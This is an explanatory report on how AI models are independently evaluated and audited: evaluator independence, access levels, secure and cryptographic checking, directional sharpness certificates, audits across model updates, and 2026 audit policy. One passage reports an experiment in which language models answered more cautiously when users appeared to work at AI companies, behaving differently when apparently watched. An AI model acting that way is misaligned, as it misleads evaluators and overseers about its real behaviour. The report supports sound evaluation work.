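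Even a sound trial tests only one combination of model, users and setting, and the guidelines warn against treating its result as evidence about AI in general. A sepsis trial in a hospital with a fast laboratory and enough nurses may not predict the effect in a hospital where alerts go unanswered for hours. The benefit also depends on the care patients get without the model, so a hospital that already recognises sepsis early has less to gain. If each hospital tunes the model, the next hospital won't be using the version from the trial. It can check the accuracy of its own version in a silent test, then record how quickly staff respond to alerts and how often they change treatment. If staff rarely act on the alerts, the hospital has little reason to expect the benefit found in the trial.

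## Who evaluates, and what access the evaluator needs

A hospital can run a silent test on its own patients with little help from the developer, but it needs the developer's cooperation to search the training data for copies of its test cases, attack the classifier using gradients or find out how many versions the developer tried. How much to trust an evaluation therefore depends on what the developer let the evaluator see and how free the evaluator was to look for and report faults.

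### Four kinds of independence

People call an evaluator independent for at least four reasons: it has no financial interest in the result, it chooses the questions, it uses separate data, or it is free to publish. Any of these can be true without the others.

An evaluator with no financial interest has less reason to make flattering choices, such as leaving out difficult images, but can still make honest mistakes. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, accepts that developers have better access to the relevant material and that their self-assessments are more mature than outside ones. It still considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may judge themselves leniently. Outside evaluators can also have incentives other than money. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is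 safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage it to stay on good terms with them, although it takes no other payment from them.

An evaluator who chooses the questions guards against a test designed around the model's strengths. If the University of Michigan team that first tested Epic's sepsis model had accepted Epic's definition of sepsis, it would probably have missed the main problem. If the developer of the X-ray classifier asks only for accuracy at the three hospitals that supplied its data, even an honest evaluator will report 92% accuracy and may never learn that the classifier relies on traces of the portable scanner. An evaluator who asks about the scanner but uses the developer's labels will still repeat any errors in those labels.

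Testing on separate data guards against leakage and against faults specific to the developer's dataset, but not against a mistake that both sides make. If the developer and the evaluator both take their labels from radiology reports, a model can score well on both tests by giving the same wrong answers. In the civil war research, Wang criticised an earlier team's methods and then reused its faulty data. Agreement between two evaluators is much stronger evidence if they could have made different mistakes, for example because one used radiologists' labels and the other used CT scans.

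An evaluator's freedom to publish guards against selective reporting, where a developer commissions several honest evaluations and releases only the best result. Publishing all the results would solve this problem, but it wouldn't correct a fault that all the tests share.

### What each level of access can support

| Access | Accuracy | Robustness | Generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | Whether the developer's method supports the claimed score | Which changes the developer tested | Whether the stated training population resembles the target |
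| Queries that return only an answer | Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on the evaluator's own labelled cases | Average performance under stated changes; an upper bound on worst-case robustness | Accuracy on a labelled sample from one target, but not whether that target was new to the model |
| Answers with confidence scores | Also AUC, calibration and the effect of other thresholds | Better-guided attacks, so often a tighter upper bound | Estimates without target labels, if an assumption about the shift holds |
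| Weights (the model's internal parameters) | Confirmation of which version the evaluator tested | Gradient attacks and mathematical verification | Some evidence of what the model uses or has seen in training |
| Training data, code and logs | Leakage, duplicates and the number of versions tried | Whether the developer trained on the same changes as in the test | Whether the target is new; withheld-data experiments, given enough computing power |
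| Outcomes in use | Accuracy on real patients, if someone also follows up those the model didn't flag | Performance under the disturbances that occurred | Accuracy at this site and in this period, but not at the next one |

More access to the model doesn't always allow a better evaluation. A hospital that has its patients' outcomes but not the weights can measure local accuracy better than an auditor with only the weights. The weights matter most for testing robustness, because they allow stronger attacks, and a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. They also help in testing for contamination, as with GradAudit.

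Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An engineer might explain in a minute why a dataset contains no images from one of the scanners.

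Using queries to evaluate language models has a particular weakness, because a model may respond to signs of who is asking. In an experiment Krywko describes, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. An evaluator could instead send the same test questions from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers.

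Evaluators also need time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a standard for evaluation conditions that several organisations have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A radiologist would need more than three working days just to check the altered images in the corruption test of the X-ray classifier.

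### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to keep some material confidential. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Patients whose records are in medical training data may not have agreed to let an auditor see them. Details of the data and training methods can also help competitors.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving a right to redact in a first proposal already defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects decisions about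 redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical.

The Software Alliance, an industry group, raised another objection in comments to NTIA. It argued that companies would examine their systems less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. This is plausible, but it isn't an argument against outside tests.

Security and privacy are also stronger reasons for not publishing or copying material than for refusing to let a vetted auditor examine it. The dispute over redaction would be easier to settle if the evaluator could always publish the conclusion, mark each omission and state whether the omitted material weakens the claim. For example, an evaluator could withhold the name of a hospital that supplied training data and still report that 100 test patients were also in the training data.

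### Checking without disclosure

An evaluator can examine data without taking a copy. The developer can let the evaluator work in a secure room, or run the evaluator's program on its own computers and release only the agreed results. For the X-ray classifier, the developer and the hospital could use a shared secret key to turn their patient numbers into codes, and a third party without the key could count the matches. They would learn how many of the hospital's test patients appear in the list the developer supplied, but not whether that list was complete.

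Cryptographic proofs can address part of this problem. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a code that commits it to a dataset, so that nobody can later swap in a different one. A zero-knowledge proof of training then shows that a stated training procedure, run on the committed data, produced this model.

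Such a proof can expose a developer who skipped an expensive training step. But it doesn't show that the labels were right or that the data represent any hospital's patients, and a model trained as claimed can still rely on a shortcut.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves as an assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure access | The evaluator's program gave this result on the data supplied | The data are complete and belong to this model; the target resembles the cases tested |
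| Proof of training | The stated procedure turned the committed data into this model | The data are genuine and suitable; how the model performs on any target |
| Proof of directional sharpness | A stability measure for this model and dataset is below a threshold | The data are genuine; the measure tracks generalisation; the target has the same distribution as the source |

### Directional sharpness

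*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, June 2026) proposes the last method in the table. The aim is to certify generalisation without relying on a particular test set. Generalisation here means a small gap between the model's error on its training data and its error on new cases from the same distribution.

Their measure builds on sharpness, which is how much a model's training loss (a measure of its error) can rise when someone changes its parameters slightly:

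$$S(w)=\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\big[L(w+\epsilon)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the training loss and $\rho$ for the largest change allowed. Models with low sharpness have often generalised better in experiments. A single measurement over all the training data can miss problems, however, because opposing effects from different cases cancel out. Tan and colleagues therefore test how steady the sharpness is while they disturb the model:

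1. Draw a small random batch of training cases, such as 16 images.
2. Estimate the model's sharpness $s_t$ on this batch, and record its loss $L_t$.
3. Adjust the parameters by one small step of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks regions where sharpness is low.
4. Repeat this five or ten times with new batches.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of $\log(s_t^2/L_t)$, with a tiny constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

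A low value means the sharpness stayed steady in proportion to the loss. Across 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of up to 0.90 with the measured gap between test and training loss, while the best older sharpness measure in the comparison reached 0.64.

The researchers also compared good models with deliberately faulty ones that had the same test accuracy. In one comparison, they trained the faulty model on images, half of which had a coloured square in the corner that revealed the answer. Its directional sharpness was about 12 times that of the good model, while their ordinary sharpness hardly differed.

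This result doesn't show that the method would catch the X-ray classifier's use of the portable scanner, because Tan and colleagues calculated sharpness on clean images, without the squares. The developer of the X-ray classifier has no version of its data without the scanner traces, and a model that relies on those traces might look stable on images that contain them.

Proving directional sharpness takes much less computation than proving the whole training process. For VGG-11, an older image classifier, the researchers estimate 89 minutes for a proof of directional sharpness and 118,671 hours, or over 13 years, for a proof of training. They extrapolated both figures from an earlier system's results and didn't run either proof. Large language models have far more parameters, so even the sharpness proof could take a lot of computation for them.

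The proof establishes only that the measure is below a threshold for this model and this committed dataset. The researchers state that it doesn't prove the link between the measure and generalisation, and that it assumes someone has authenticated the data. The verifier must also choose the threshold, using models of known quality on similar tasks.

Even a perfect certificate of a small gap between training and held-out accuracy would not establish how the model performs on a new population. The invented classifier that relied on the portable scanner may have had no such gap, yet it did badly at the new hospital. A buyer would also need an accuracy figure, because a poor model can have a small gap.

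### Why an evaluation expires

An evaluation applies to one version of a model. If version 2.2 of the X-ray classifier fixes a fault with one scanner but performs worse on another, the results for version 2.1 won't show the decline. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a comprehensive audit can take several months, so the model may change before the auditor finishes.

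A hospital can do a simple first check by running both versions of the model on its recent radiographs and counting how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10 of 1,000 images, accuracy can have changed by at most 1 percentage point. But if all 10 images come from the 80 patients with pneumonia, sensitivity may have changed by as much as 12.5 points. A radiologist should therefore look at those 10 images before the hospital switches versions.

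In January 2026, Ajarra and Basu investigated whether one audit of a model could also cover its future updates. Their theory mainly concerns statistical parity, the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan. The model's owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's answers, and specifies a set of models that will include the next version. The auditor estimates the current model's parity and looks for models in the set with nearly the same value. An update to one of those models would leave parity almost unchanged.

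If the set is a finite list, the auditor can in effect check every model on it in advance. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, with the earlier bound for many models tested on the same cases. To estimate accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 738 labelled cases for one model, 2,120 for a list of 1,000 and 3,501 for a list of a million. The bound that Ajarra and Basu prove for parity also grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

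Auditing is harder when the set of possible models is infinite, because the number of cases needed then depends on how flexible the models are, meaning how many different patterns of answers they can produce. If their flexibility is unlimited, no sample is large enough, because a new version could match the old one on every audited case and differ on the rest. Real networks have a finite number of parameters, so this result doesn't rule out auditing them, but a very flexible network may need more labelled cases than anyone can collect.

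One earlier proposal avoided the problem by allowing only updates that leave the model's answers on the audited cases unchanged. Ajarra and Basu object that this would block almost any meaningful update, because the proposal uses enough cases to approximately reconstruct the model.

They tested their own method on criminal records and school results, replacing a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, they report errors in the estimated parity of 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points in their table, but below 0.5 points in their text.

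The theory is of limited use for auditing accuracy so far. An appendix extends it to prediction error and robustness, but states that auditing error in this way may have no direct practical use. The owner must also describe all possible updates in advance, which the developer of a language model could hardly do. The guarantee applies only to the population from which the audited cases were drawn, so it doesn't cover a different patient population.

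A hospital can treat each new version of a model as untested until someone has at least counted the cases where its output differs from the old version's. This requires the developer to announce every update and keep the old version available.

### Evaluators' position in late 2026

Evaluators doubt how far their results apply to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on AI evaluation, added that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test whole systems, or several agents together, instead of single models. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts evaluations among the best evidence available about the safety of companies' models.

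Evaluators have little bargaining power. A developer can refuse access to an unreleased model or grant it for only a few days, and outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate the terms, and that only legal requirements would change this.

Conflicts of interest are also common. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Edwards warned Krywko that embedding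 auditors in companies invites "cultural capture".

Requiring complete separation between evaluators and AI companies could also exclude people with the necessary expertise. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such people will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. If evaluators disclose their ties, readers can at least look for a second evaluator with different ones.

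### Voluntary commitments and legal duties

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), one page long. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, outside auditors who check them independently, and a board committee that reviews the audit reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

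After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

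Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. The law covers developers of frontier AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the audits as reviews of developers' safety practices. They do not have to test how well a model performs, so NPR's report in the autumn of 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation is true of performance tests but not of safety audits.

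Federal law could still override the Illinois duty. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits nationally, but none had passed by late November 2026. A section of one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing audit duties on developers. One of the bill's sponsors, however, wrote in a November summary that more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

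Neither the accord nor the Illinois law would give a hospital an accuracy figure for the X-ray classifier. Auditors under the accord check companies' controls, and the Illinois audits cover catastrophic risks from the largest developers. A narrow scope can also make a legal duty ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

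Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to what the hospital needs, because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. But it doesn't itself require an outside evaluator, and the EU has postponed it. The duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

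Hospitals can write their own requirements into purchase contracts. A contract could give the hospital the right to run a silent test before paying, receive confidence scores as well as answers, get notice of every update and publish its findings. Developers may find it harder to refuse a group of hospitals that buy together than a small nonprofit.
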